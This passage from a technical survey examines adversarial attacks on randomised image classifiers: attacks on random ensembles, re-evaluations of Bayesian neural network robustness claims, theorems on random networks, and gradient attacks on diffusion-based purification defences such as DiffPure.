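Projection back into the budget cannot increase the distance to z, because z is within the budget. Each step therefore reduces the squared distance by at least ηγ/m until every member is wrong. If the starting distance is D, this happens after at most mD²/(ηγ) steps. The gradient is then zero, so the picture stops changing. Since there are finitely many possible pools, one small enough step size and one large enough T work for all of them.

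In the example with a budget of 1.2, the largest possible γ is 0.049. For a run that starts from (−0.9, 0) with a step size equal to γ, the bound is 614 steps, although the run above needed only six larger steps. The bound has limited practical use because an attacker doesn't know γ in advance. If PGD fails after T steps, it may be impossible to fool all the members at once, or the region that fools them all may be very small.

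If that region is a single point, even this argument does not apply. With a budget of exactly 0.8√2, about 1.131, the only point that fools both f₁ and f₂ is (−0.8, −0.8), where both scores are zero. With a step size of 0.3, the second stage reaches (−0.798, −0.802) after six steps, where f₁ is still correct by a margin of 0.002. The next step moves the picture away to (−0.863, −0.731). A step size of 0.8 happens to land exactly on the point. Smaller steps normally bring the loss closer to zero without reaching it, so the attack rejects f₂. This matters little to an attacker, since a slightly larger budget gives the region an interior, but it leaves the maximality theorem without a proof for such cases.

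### How the order of members affects the result

Even when PGD works perfectly, the order of the members determines which maximal set the attack reaches. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four members whose maximal sets are {h₁, h₂, h₃}, {h₁, h₄} and {h₃, h₄}. If h₁ to h₄ have probabilities 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.30, and the attack goes from most to least probable, it starts with h₄, adds h₁ and then has to reject h₂ and h₃. It ends with an error of 0.54, while fooling h₁, h₂ and h₃ would give 0.70.

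With two members, starting with the more probable one always gives the optimum if PGD finds a suitable perturbation whenever one exists. With more members, the attacker can repeat the climb in several random orders and keep the best result. In the four-member example, 14 of the 24 orders lead to the best set, so five random orders would all miss it only about 1% of the time. For linear members, any order that begins with the members of an optimal set leads to that set. However, the number of orders grows so fast that trying them all is feasible only for small ensembles.

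### The version for neural networks

Networks usually have more than two labels, so for each member the attack chooses the highest-scoring wrong label. It then minimises the reverse hinge loss on the gap between the true label's score and the wrong label's. This loss is not convex for a deep network, so PGD may fail to fool a pool even when a suitable perturbation exists.

The attack therefore uses a looser acceptance rule. It keeps a new perturbation if it raises the error probability of the whole ensemble, even if it does not fool every member of the pool. It then resets the pool to the members that the current image fools. The attack can drop a member if doing so lets it fool others with a higher total probability. The maximality theorem does not cover this version.

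### Tests on random linear classifiers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues first tested the attacks on linear members with random weight vectors in 128 dimensions, using an ℓ2 budget of 1. They attacked 1,000 random ensembles of each size, up to 14 members. The average error fell for all three attacks as the ensembles grew, but the climber always caused the highest error.

The climber's lead depended on how far the decision boundaries were from the clean image. When almost all the boundaries were about 0.25 away, the climber was nearly always optimal, averaged-loss PGD did very well with up to six members, and ARC got much worse as members were added. At an average distance of 0.75, the three attacks performed more similarly.

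This is partly because random directions in 128 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so fooling several members together takes a perturbation about as long as the square root of the sum of their squared distances. For fourteen members at a distance of 0.25, that length is about 0.94, which is within the budget. For two members at 0.75, it is 1.06, which exceeds the budget, so the attacker can typically fool only one, and ARC can also do that.

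The climber is much slower than ARC, however. In the extended version, it runs 200 or 2m² PGD steps for each pool, whichever is larger, where m is the number of members in the ensemble. With fourteen members, that is 392 steps for each of fourteen growing pools, or up to 41,160 gradients of individual members, compared with fourteen gradients for ARC.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

For the tests on networks, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues took ensembles of three, five or eight networks trained by various methods, and used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. They gave the climber fewer steps than the other attacks so that it would not win simply by computing more. The largest number of gradients that each attack could compute in one run was:

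| Members | Lattice climber, 50 steps | ARC, 200 steps | Averaged-loss PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 750 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 1,800 | 6,400 | 4,000 |

Averaged-loss PGD also had random starts and five restarts, which the other two did not. The paper gives each attack's best result over several settings. At a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy on some of the ensembles was:

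| Training method and number of members | Averaged-loss PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 8 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| GAL, 3 | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL, 8 | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| DVERGE, 5 | 35.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training, 5 | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 5 | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| BARRE, 5 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| MRBoost, 5 (ResNet-18) | 47.1% | 51.4% | 46.5% |

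GAL trains members to have dissimilar gradients. BARRE and MRBoost are boosting methods, and BARRE is designed specifically for random ensembles.

Averaging was the strongest attack on all three ADP ensembles at this budget. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that one direction works against many members at once because ADP does not explicitly make the members' gradients dissimilar. For the eight GAL networks, they suggest that the gradients differ near the clean image but that the members share a weakness elsewhere within the budget. An attack that takes enough steps along the average gradient could then reach that weakness.

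The climber did best on all nine of the more robust ensembles, which were trained adversarially or by boosting. It beat ARC by 4.9 percentage points on average and by at least 3.8 on each ensemble. Averaged-loss PGD also beat ARC on eight of the nine. The climber beat averaged-loss PGD by about 3.3 points on average, but by only 0.6 on the ResNet-18 ensemble.

More computation improved the climber further. Adding random starts, five restarts and more steps reduced accuracy from 39.9% to 36.5% on the five DVERGE networks with adversarial training. The same changes to ARC reduced accuracy only from 44.6% to 43.6%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also compared random orders with all 120 possible orders on four ensembles of five networks, and ten random orders came within 0.4 percentage points of the full search. Even the full search does not certify robustness, because PGD may miss perturbations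 in every order.

Tests in the 2023 preprint suggest that the limit of 50 steps mattered. With 100 steps and a slightly larger budget of 8/255, the climber reduced accuracy on eight DVERGE networks to 2.6%, whereas the 2025 paper reports 15.0%. The step sizes also differed, and the 2025 figure is an average over three training runs, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that adversarial training with the climber, the stronger attack, did not produce a better defence than training with averaged-loss PGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ensembles of ResNet-20 networks reached 49.6% robust accuracy when trained against the climber and 50.0% when trained against averaged-loss PGD. For very small networks, training against the climber was clearly worse, at 27.2% compared with 34.1%.

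### When the attacker doesn't know the probabilities

All three attacks assume that the attacker knows how likely the defender is to choose each member. The randomised attack of Perdomo and Singer does not need this knowledge. It aims to make the lowest error probability among the members as high as possible:

maximise over Q the minimum over i of P( hᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y ), with δ drawn from Q

Here Q is a probability distribution over allowed perturbations. With a budget of 1, any single perturbation leaves at least one of f₁ and f₂ correct. Choosing between (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with equal probability fools each member half the time, so the error is 0.5 regardless of how the defender chooses between f₁ and f₂.

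This is a zero-sum game, played on one picture, in which the defender chooses a member from a finite set and the attacker chooses a perturbation. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) addresses the more general question of whether an equilibrium always exists when both the classifier and the attacker can randomise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit it with proving that one does.

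Perdomo and Singer compute the attacker's strategy with multiplicative weights, a standard method for solving such games. It gives each of the n members a weight, initially 1/n, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the perturbation that causes the highest error if the weights are the defender's probabilities. A procedure that does this is a best-response oracle.
2. Multiply the weight of every member that this perturbation fools by 1 − β, where β is between 0 and 1, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

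Members gain weight when a perturbation fails to fool them, so later perturbations concentrate on them. At the end, the attacker chooses uniformly at random among the perturbations from all rounds. With β = 0.5 and a budget of 1, the first round might fool f₁, which lowers its weight from 1/2 to 1/3. The second round then fools f₂, which makes the weights equal again. The attack keeps alternating between the two, so the final choice is the coin toss described above.

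With an exact oracle, the attack comes within δ of the best possible value after 4 ln(n)/δ² rounds, where δ now stands for the allowed gap. For five members and a gap of 0.1, that is 644 rounds. The experiments used 30 rounds, for which the theorem guarantees a gap of only about 0.46. In practice, the attack converged much faster than the theorem guarantees.

Each round requires a best response, and finding one is NP-hard for large ensembles. If the ensemble has only a few linear members, the attacker can find it exactly by solving kⁿ convex programs. Otherwise, Perdomo and Singer run PGD on a weighted sum of reverse hinge losses. The result is at most a best response for the loss, and may not be one for the error.

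They tested both oracles on five linear classifiers trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 in the MNIST dataset. Each classifier used a different random quarter of the pixels. The table shows the average accuracy of the five, and the accuracy of a defender who uses the most robust member for each picture.

| Attack | Average member | Most robust member |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 31.4% | 55% |
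| Exact best response, one round | 12% | 30% |
| Exact best response, 30 rounds | 13.4% | 16.8% |
| PGD best response, 30 rounds | 34.6% | 52% |

Randomising the attack nearly halved the accuracy of the most robust member, but made the attack 1.4 points less effective against a defender who chooses a member uniformly at random. The PGD oracle did much worse than the exact one. Perdomo and Singer chose a budget at which the attacker could not always fool all five members at once. When the attacker cannot do so, minimising the reverse hinge loss can lead to a point that fools few of them.

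On five ImageNet networks with different architectures, only the PGD oracle was practical, and it worked better there. One round reduced the most robust member's accuracy to 36%, and repeating the rounds reduced it to 24.2%. An attack on the networks' averaged scores left the most robust member at 55%. These figures come from 100 images that all five networks classified correctly before the attack.

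## Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw produces a complete network. Training starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w and adjusts it according to how well each choice of weights explains the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The adjusted distribution is called the posterior. Two networks that were equally probable beforehand and fit the training pictures equally well stay equally probable, even if they disagree completely about other pictures.

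To classify a picture, the defender usually draws many sets of weights from the posterior, averages the networks' output probabilities and picks the most probable label. From about 2018, several researchers claimed that this averaging makes Bayesian networks resistant to adversarial examples without special training.

### How to attack the averaged prediction

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples that approach the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference needs less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. Dropout that stays on during prediction is also a form of approximate variational inference.

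A white-box attacker can sample from whichever distribution the defender uses. Each step of the attack draws m sets of weights, averages the networks' output probabilities p(x; w), and differentiates the loss of that average with respect to the picture:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( (1/m) Σⱼ p(xₜ; wⱼ), y ) ) )

This is the form of EOT that suits a defender who averages probabilities. Some of the disputed tests averaged the gradients of the separate losses instead.

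### A theorem about vanishing gradients

The main theoretical argument for robustness comes from Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Their theorem concerns the data manifold, the set of all pictures that the source of the data can produce. At almost every point on it, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the posterior:

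E[ ∇ₓ L(x, w) ] = 0, with w drawn from p(w | D)

The theorem assumes a fully trained, infinitely wide network and unlimited training data. It also assumes that the weights are drawn from the exact posterior and that the prior does not favour some weights over others.

The proof splits the gradient into a component along the data manifold and a normal component, at right angles to it. Under these assumptions every network drawn fits the data perfectly, so the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold and the component along it is zero too. The normal component points towards pictures unlike any in the data. For each network with normal gradient v, Carbone and colleagues construct another that agrees with it on the manifold but has normal gradient −v. The two fit the data equally well, so they should be equally probable and their gradients should cancel.

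Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in every real picture. Near one picture of a penguin, two equally probable networks give the scores 1 + 3x₂ and 1 − 3x₂, where a positive score means "penguin". Lowering x₂ below −1/3 fools the first network, and raising it above 1/3 fools the second. The average score is always 1, so no perturbation fools the averaged prediction. But a defender who answers with one randomly drawn network errs with probability 0.5 at x₂ = 0.4, where the scores are 2.2 and −0.2.

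The cancellation argument is incomplete because finding an opposite network for each network does not show that the two kinds have equal total probability. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extension by the same team, describes the earlier cancellation as a conjecture.

Following the gradient of the loss can also fail, because a smooth loss that is never negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero. In the example, if the loss is the squared distance of the score from 1, it equals 9x₂² for both networks. Its gradient at the clean picture is zero for each network, even without averaging, although each network is easy to fool. An attacker could follow the gradient of the score instead.

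The 2022 theorem avoids both problems. It concerns the gradient of the network's output and uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions for which exact calculations are possible. The average output at a picture x is a weighted sum of its similarities K(x, xᵢ) to the training pictures xᵢ. Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin. A normal direction v is then at right angles to every training picture. If K depends only on the inner product x·xᵢ, moving along v leaves it unchanged, because

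(x + tv)·xᵢ = x·xᵢ

The normal gradient of the average output is therefore zero for a training set of any size. The theorem does not require the spread of the normal gradients to be zero, so individual draws of the weights can still be vulnerable. Photographs are unlikely to fill a linear subspace, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for curved manifolds.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

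If the similarity depends only on inner products with the training pictures, the average output stays the same however far the attacker moves along v. The similarity for a fully connected Bayesian network also depends on x·x, the squared length of the picture. If v has length 1, moving a distance t along it increases this squared length to x·x + t². The average output therefore has zero slope at t = 0, but it can change at larger t.

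In the two-network example, subtracting 4x₂² from both scores leaves their values and gradients on real pictures unchanged, but the average score becomes 1 − 4x₂². This average is still flat at the clean picture and turns negative once x₂ moves more than 0.5 in either direction. PGD that starts exactly at the clean picture never moves. If it starts at x₂ = 0.01, the slope is −0.08, and repeated signed steps lead to an adversarial example. A theorem about gradients on the data manifold does not cover this second attack, because the attack starts off the manifold.

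In practice the gradient is small rather than exactly zero. Carbone and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient can still cause a full-sized step in a harmful direction. Whether the signs of such small gradients carry useful information is an empirical question.

### The reported robustness and its re-evaluation

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian neural networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They attacked 500 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, averaging gradients over 250 draws of the weights. They compared these attacks with a random one that moved every pixel up or down by the full budget. The table gives accuracy under attack.

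| Data and inference method | Random signs | One gradient step | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random changes did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four cases. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as the theorem predicts. A faulty attack would produce the same pattern. PGD was also weaker than the single-step attack in three cases, although it is normally stronger.

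Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three problems in the published code. The attack averaged gradients instead of differentiating the loss of the average prediction. The networks' scores were so large that numerical errors produced zero gradients for many pictures. The code also twice applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and limits the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46.

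After correcting the code and rescaling the scores, Feng and colleagues obtained very different accuracies on MNIST:

| Inference method | Clean | One step, reported | One step, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps and changed several things at once, so these figures do not show how much each error mattered. Averaging gradients is probably not the main cause, since Athalye and colleagues had broken activation pruning that way. Feng and colleagues say they dispute the experiments, not the theory.

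They found a different mistake in the test of a method that adds a regularisation term to make Bayesian networks robust. The original attack computed the gradient on one randomly chosen network, although the defender averaged over many. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, correcting the attack reduced accuracy from 25.3% to 8.6% with one gradient step, and from 3.6% to 0.04% with PGD.

### Tests with four inference methods

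Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. They used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for all three datasets in the study. The methods included HMC, dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference, which works with the functions that the weights produce instead of the weights themselves. The attacker used ten draws per step and the defender averaged 100. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was:

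| Inference method | MNIST, small network | FashionMNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| No Bayesian inference | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

On the two simpler datasets, the ordinary network did slightly better than every Bayesian one. Testing only with a single-step gradient attack would have given a misleading ranking. On MNIST, that attack left function-space inference with 41.9% accuracy and ordinary variational inference with 2.6%, but PGD succeeded against both.

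These budgets are large enough to defeat most undefended networks, so they could hide a modest benefit. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger networks with accurate posteriors remains untested.

A Bayesian network might also protect its users by rejecting inputs when its predictions are uncertain. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network misclassifies every attacked picture and gets every clean one right, this average is 87.5% when all the attacked pictures are rejected first, 50% when pictures are rejected at random, and 12.5% when all the clean pictures are rejected first.

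The paper's attack on this defence, PGD+, uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to make the network more certain of its answer. On MNIST, it reduced the scores of the three approximate methods to between 17.5% and 27.3%. HMC still scored 60.2%, which is better than random rejection, so the conclusion that every method fails is too strong for MNIST. On FashionMNIST, HMC fell to 41.3%.

### Attacks and tests in 2025 and 2026

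Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, cite the results of Feng and colleagues as showing that Bayesian methods are not guaranteed to resist attacks. They also solve a technical problem with attacking an averaged prediction. If p꜀ is the probability of the label c that the attacker wants, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓ( −log E[p꜀] ) = −E[∇ₓ p꜀] / E[p꜀]

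With sample averages in place of both expectations, the estimate has the usual bias of attacks on the loss of the average.

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multilevel estimate. The attacker chooses a level at random, with higher levels less likely, and each level uses twice as many draws as the one below. At level zero, the estimate is the plain ratio. At a higher level, the attacker computes the ratio from all the draws, subtracts the average of the ratios from the two halves, and divides by the probability of choosing that level. If level zero uses one draw, the expected corrections from one draw to two, two to four and so on add up to the difference between one draw and infinitely many. The attack then takes plain gradient steps, because using only the gradient's sign would reintroduce a bias.

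The same method can steer the network towards any chosen distribution of answers, so an attacker can change how certain the network appears as well as which label it gives. It also applies to regression, where the model predicts a number and has no decision boundary to cross.

Recent evaluations vary in how demanding they are. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats an ordinarily trained Bayesian network as an undefended baseline and adds protection during training. Its tests include 50-step PGD and PGD+ attacks.

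*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a Bayesian network with three other kinds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under a single-step gradient attack on MNIST, the Bayesian network was more accurate at small budgets but lost much of its accuracy at larger ones. The PGD test used ten steps of 1/255, which can change a pixel by at most 0.04, far less than the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed on MNIST. The proposed random-set network kept a steady accuracy as the budget of the single-step attack grew, which could mean either that it is robust or that the attack had no useful gradient.

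*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies the fast gradient sign method separately to each of 100 networks from the posterior and combines the outcomes. On a breast cancer dataset, networks with a Gaussian prior had the lowest share of safe outcomes. This approach is appropriate when the attacker sees the drawn network before choosing a perturbation. Both networks in the example with scores 1 + 3x₂ and 1 − 3x₂ would count as vulnerable under it, although no perturbation fools their average.

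### One gradient step against a fixed random network

Other theorems prove that gradient attacks succeed on networks with random weights, but in these networks someone draws the weights once and then keeps them. This describes an ordinary network just before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

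f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x), summed over i from 1 to k

Here k is the number of neurons and ψ is the activation function. Each wᵢ is a random Gaussian vector with a length of about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a vector of d numbers with length √d, and the sign of f gives the label. The network is untrained, so an attack succeeds if it changes the label with a perturbation much shorter than x.

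For a smooth activation function, the theorem states that one step along the gradient, in the direction that moves f towards zero, changes the sign of f with probability at least 1 − γ. The step's length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ), whatever the size of the picture. The input dimension d must be large compared with the logarithm of the width k, so k can be almost exponential in d. A second theorem covers rectified linear units if k is somewhat larger than d but not too close to exponential in d.

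The proof uses three facts that hold with high probability: the output f(x) has a size of about 1, the gradient has a length of about 1, and the gradient barely changes within a distance much smaller than √d. Suppose f(x) = 1.2 and the gradient has length 0.8. If f were exactly linear, a step of length 3 against the gradient would lower it by 2.4, to −1.2. Bubeck and colleagues show that the error in this prediction is at most 2.4 times the largest relative change in the gradient along the way. If the gradient changes by less than half its length, the error is below 1.2, so f must become negative. A picture of 268,203 numbers has a length of about √d, or 518, so this step is about 0.6% of the picture's length.

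*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers of rectified linear units. The narrowest layer can be much narrower than the widest, but not extremely so. The proof relies on these narrow layers because they limit how many ways a small region around the picture can pass through the rest of the network. The constants grow quickly with depth. If the number of layers grows as a sufficiently large power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

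*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width and allows many more activation functions. Its result also covers the Gaussian processes that random networks approach as their width goes to infinity. The proof requires f to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. The most general theorem for two-layer networks shows that the attack's success probability approaches 1 as the width and input dimension grow, but it doesn't say how fast. A second version gives explicit probabilities for a narrower class of activation functions.

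### Why the guarantee fails when the weights are redrawn

These theorems assume that the attacker computes the gradient on the same network that classifies the resulting input. If the defender draws new random weights for each prediction, the two networks differ.

Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network is almost a Gaussian vector with no preferred direction. When the dimension d is large, two independent vectors of this kind are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√d. Däubener and Fischer use the same fact in their analysis of attack angles. For the picture of 268,203 numbers, the cosine is about 0.002, so the step of length 3 that fools the first network changes a second network's output by about 0.005. That output is typically around 1, so its sign almost never changes.

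Averaging gradients doesn't help the attacker here, because the expected gradient is exactly zero. Reversing the sign of every aᵢ gives an equally probable network with the opposite output. If single gradients have length 0.8, the average of 100 has a length of about 0.08 and the average of 10,000 about 0.008. By the same symmetry, a freshly drawn network labels any given picture positive with probability one half, if an output of exactly zero is decided by a coin toss. The error probability is therefore 0.5 before and after any perturbation, even though a single step can fool almost any individual draw.

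Randomness protects the defender only if the weights are newly drawn. If the defender uses n fixed random networks, an attacker can add together the steps that fool each one. These steps are nearly perpendicular, so their combined length grows only as √n. If 100 networks each need a step of length 3, the combined step has a length of about 30, or 6% of the image vector's length. It fools all of them provided they stay nearly linear over that distance.

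Networks drawn from a Bayesian posterior are all fitted to the same data, so their gradients can share a direction. Feng and colleagues brought accuracy below 10% with only ten draws per attack step, even though the defender used separate draws for its predictions. The gradients of their trained networks therefore had enough in common for a perturbation to work on weights the attacker had never seen.

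## Defences that clean the input with a diffusion model

Some defences keep the classifier fixed and put a random cleaning stage in front of it. The cleaner is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it reported 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. Later attacks with the same budget reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to below 50%, mostly by using better gradients.

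### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first shrinks the picture x slightly and adds Gaussian noise z:

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The diffusion model then removes the noise. At each step a network estimates which small change would make the noisy picture more like real pictures. The defence makes that change and adds a little fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 this takes 100 steps. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. One draw therefore consists of the initial noise and the noise added over all 100 steps.

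With the CIFAR-10 noise schedule from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), the first stage multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on pixel values from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.06 on that scale, so the noise in each number is about five times the perturbation. But the perturbation can change all 3,072 numbers, which gives it an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, or ten times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. The distributions of noisy copies of the clean and attacked pictures therefore hardly overlap, and the argument behind randomised smoothing gives no guarantee at this budget.

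Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about the method, neither of which is a certificate. The first shows that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, but not how close. The second bounds the distance between the cleaned picture and the original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it never shows that cleaning brings the picture nearer to the original.

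Adding more noise can help remove an attack, but too much also destroys the content of the picture. The diffusion model can then turn a picture from one class into a picture from another, which *NADD* (2026) calls purification error.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original picture. By the chain rule, this is

√α · J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J₁₀₀ᵀ ∇L

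where ∇L is the gradient at the cleaned picture and Jᵢ is the matrix that describes how the output of denoising step i responds to its input. Each Jᵢ depends on the internal activations of a deep network. Standard software keeps all of them until the backward pass, so 100 steps take about 100 times the memory of one.

Errors also compound over the steps. If a method overestimates the response in one direction by 1% per step and underestimates it in another by 1%, the ratio between the two responses is wrong by a factor of 7.4 after 100 steps.

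The solution that takes the least computation is BPDA, whose backward pass treats the cleaning as if it had changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well for filters and JPEG compression, which change the picture only slightly, but much less well for diffusion models, which alter even clean pictures considerably. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, far higher than under attacks with better gradients.

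Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which keeps memory use constant by reconstructing the intermediate pictures instead of storing them. It starts from the cleaned picture and solves a second equation that runs through the denoising in reverse, updating the gradient on the way. The gradient is accurate only if the reconstruction is. In an exaggerated example, each denoising step multiplies a number by 0.9, and a simple solver approximately undoes it by multiplying by 1.1. After 100 steps in each direction, a number that started at 1 comes back as 0.37, so the solver evaluates the gradients at the wrong points.

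This error can make a defence appear to improve robustness when it reduces it. Lee and Kim added SODEF, a defence that does not use a diffusion model, to a classifier with 53.69% robust accuracy. They measured the combination's robust accuracy at 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with direct differentiation.

Differentiating directly through DiffPure needs too much memory, so Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, perhaps ten instead of a hundred. The attacker can differentiate through these steps directly and obtain the surrogate's exact gradient, although the surrogate is a slightly different defence from DiffPure.

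The last approach gives the exact gradient of the real defence. The attacker runs the cleaning once, storing only the picture after each step, and then works backwards through the steps. At each one, the attacker reruns the step to recover its activations, applies the chain rule and discards the activations. This requires one extra run of the cleaning. Kang, Song and Li (2023) say in *DiffAttack* that they were the first to use this approach against diffusion defences.

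### Faults in the recomputed gradient

Recomputation is exact only if the second run repeats the first. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report faults in every earlier implementation they examined. One fault came from rounding. The solver and the recomputing code stored time values in different number formats, so they called the network at slightly different times. On one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's settings, the resulting gradient error was as large in norm as the correct gradient.

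This error does not establish Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one. A gradient of the correct length but 60 degrees off would give the same error. So would one twice as long in the correct direction, and the latter would not affect a signed attack. The drop in accuracy after they corrected the code is better evidence that the fault mattered.

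A more serious fault affects guided defences such as GDMP, which pull each denoising step towards the original input. The input therefore influences the result at every step, not just at the start, but earlier attacks left these extra paths out of the gradient. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so leaving out these paths removes the whole gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on one classifier. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing paths and found 25.78% for a majority vote over 128 cleanings. When they counted a single wrong answer among the 128 as a failure, robust accuracy was only 2.73%.

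### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each figure comes from cleaning the final attacked image once. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. The figures for Kang and Liu are the ones Kassis and colleagues quote.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
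| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | PGD | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack with an extra loss | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues | Recomputed | AutoAttack | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Recomputed, corrected | AutoAttack | 48.05% |

Nie and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 draws and tested 512 pictures. Lee and Kim also used 20 draws, with 200 steps of PGD. The first four rows show that they needed both of their changes, the better gradient and the switch to PGD, to lower accuracy by almost 24 points. The better gradient alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only seven points, and PGD with the old gradient was weaker than AutoAttack. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the choice of attack mattered much less, with accuracy of 79.45% under PGD and 81.70% under AutoAttack.

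Kang and colleagues suspected that gradients shrink or explode as they pass through thousands of layers. They added a loss at intermediate cleaning steps that pushes each partly cleaned image away from the equally noisy image produced while noise was being added. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they reported that their attack left accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than earlier attacks did.

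They support the extra loss with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of noised and partly cleaned pictures. The bound is the sum of a term for the diffusion model's error and further terms, one of which grows with the perturbation. A large distance is supposed to imply a large model error. But at the CIFAR-10 budget and DiffPure's noise level, the perturbation term alone is about 1.41. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound holds however small the model's error is. The theorem also leaves out the classifier, so it cannot guarantee a wrong label.

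Kassis and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy without the extra loss, with only ten attack steps but 128 draws per step. They tested 256 images, so each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. The differences between 46.84%, 46.88% and 48.05% are therefore too small to show which method is best. On a single cleaning, the exact gradient of DiffPure was no better than Lee and Kim's approximation. For GDMP, the exact gradient lowered accuracy from about 24% to 19.53%.

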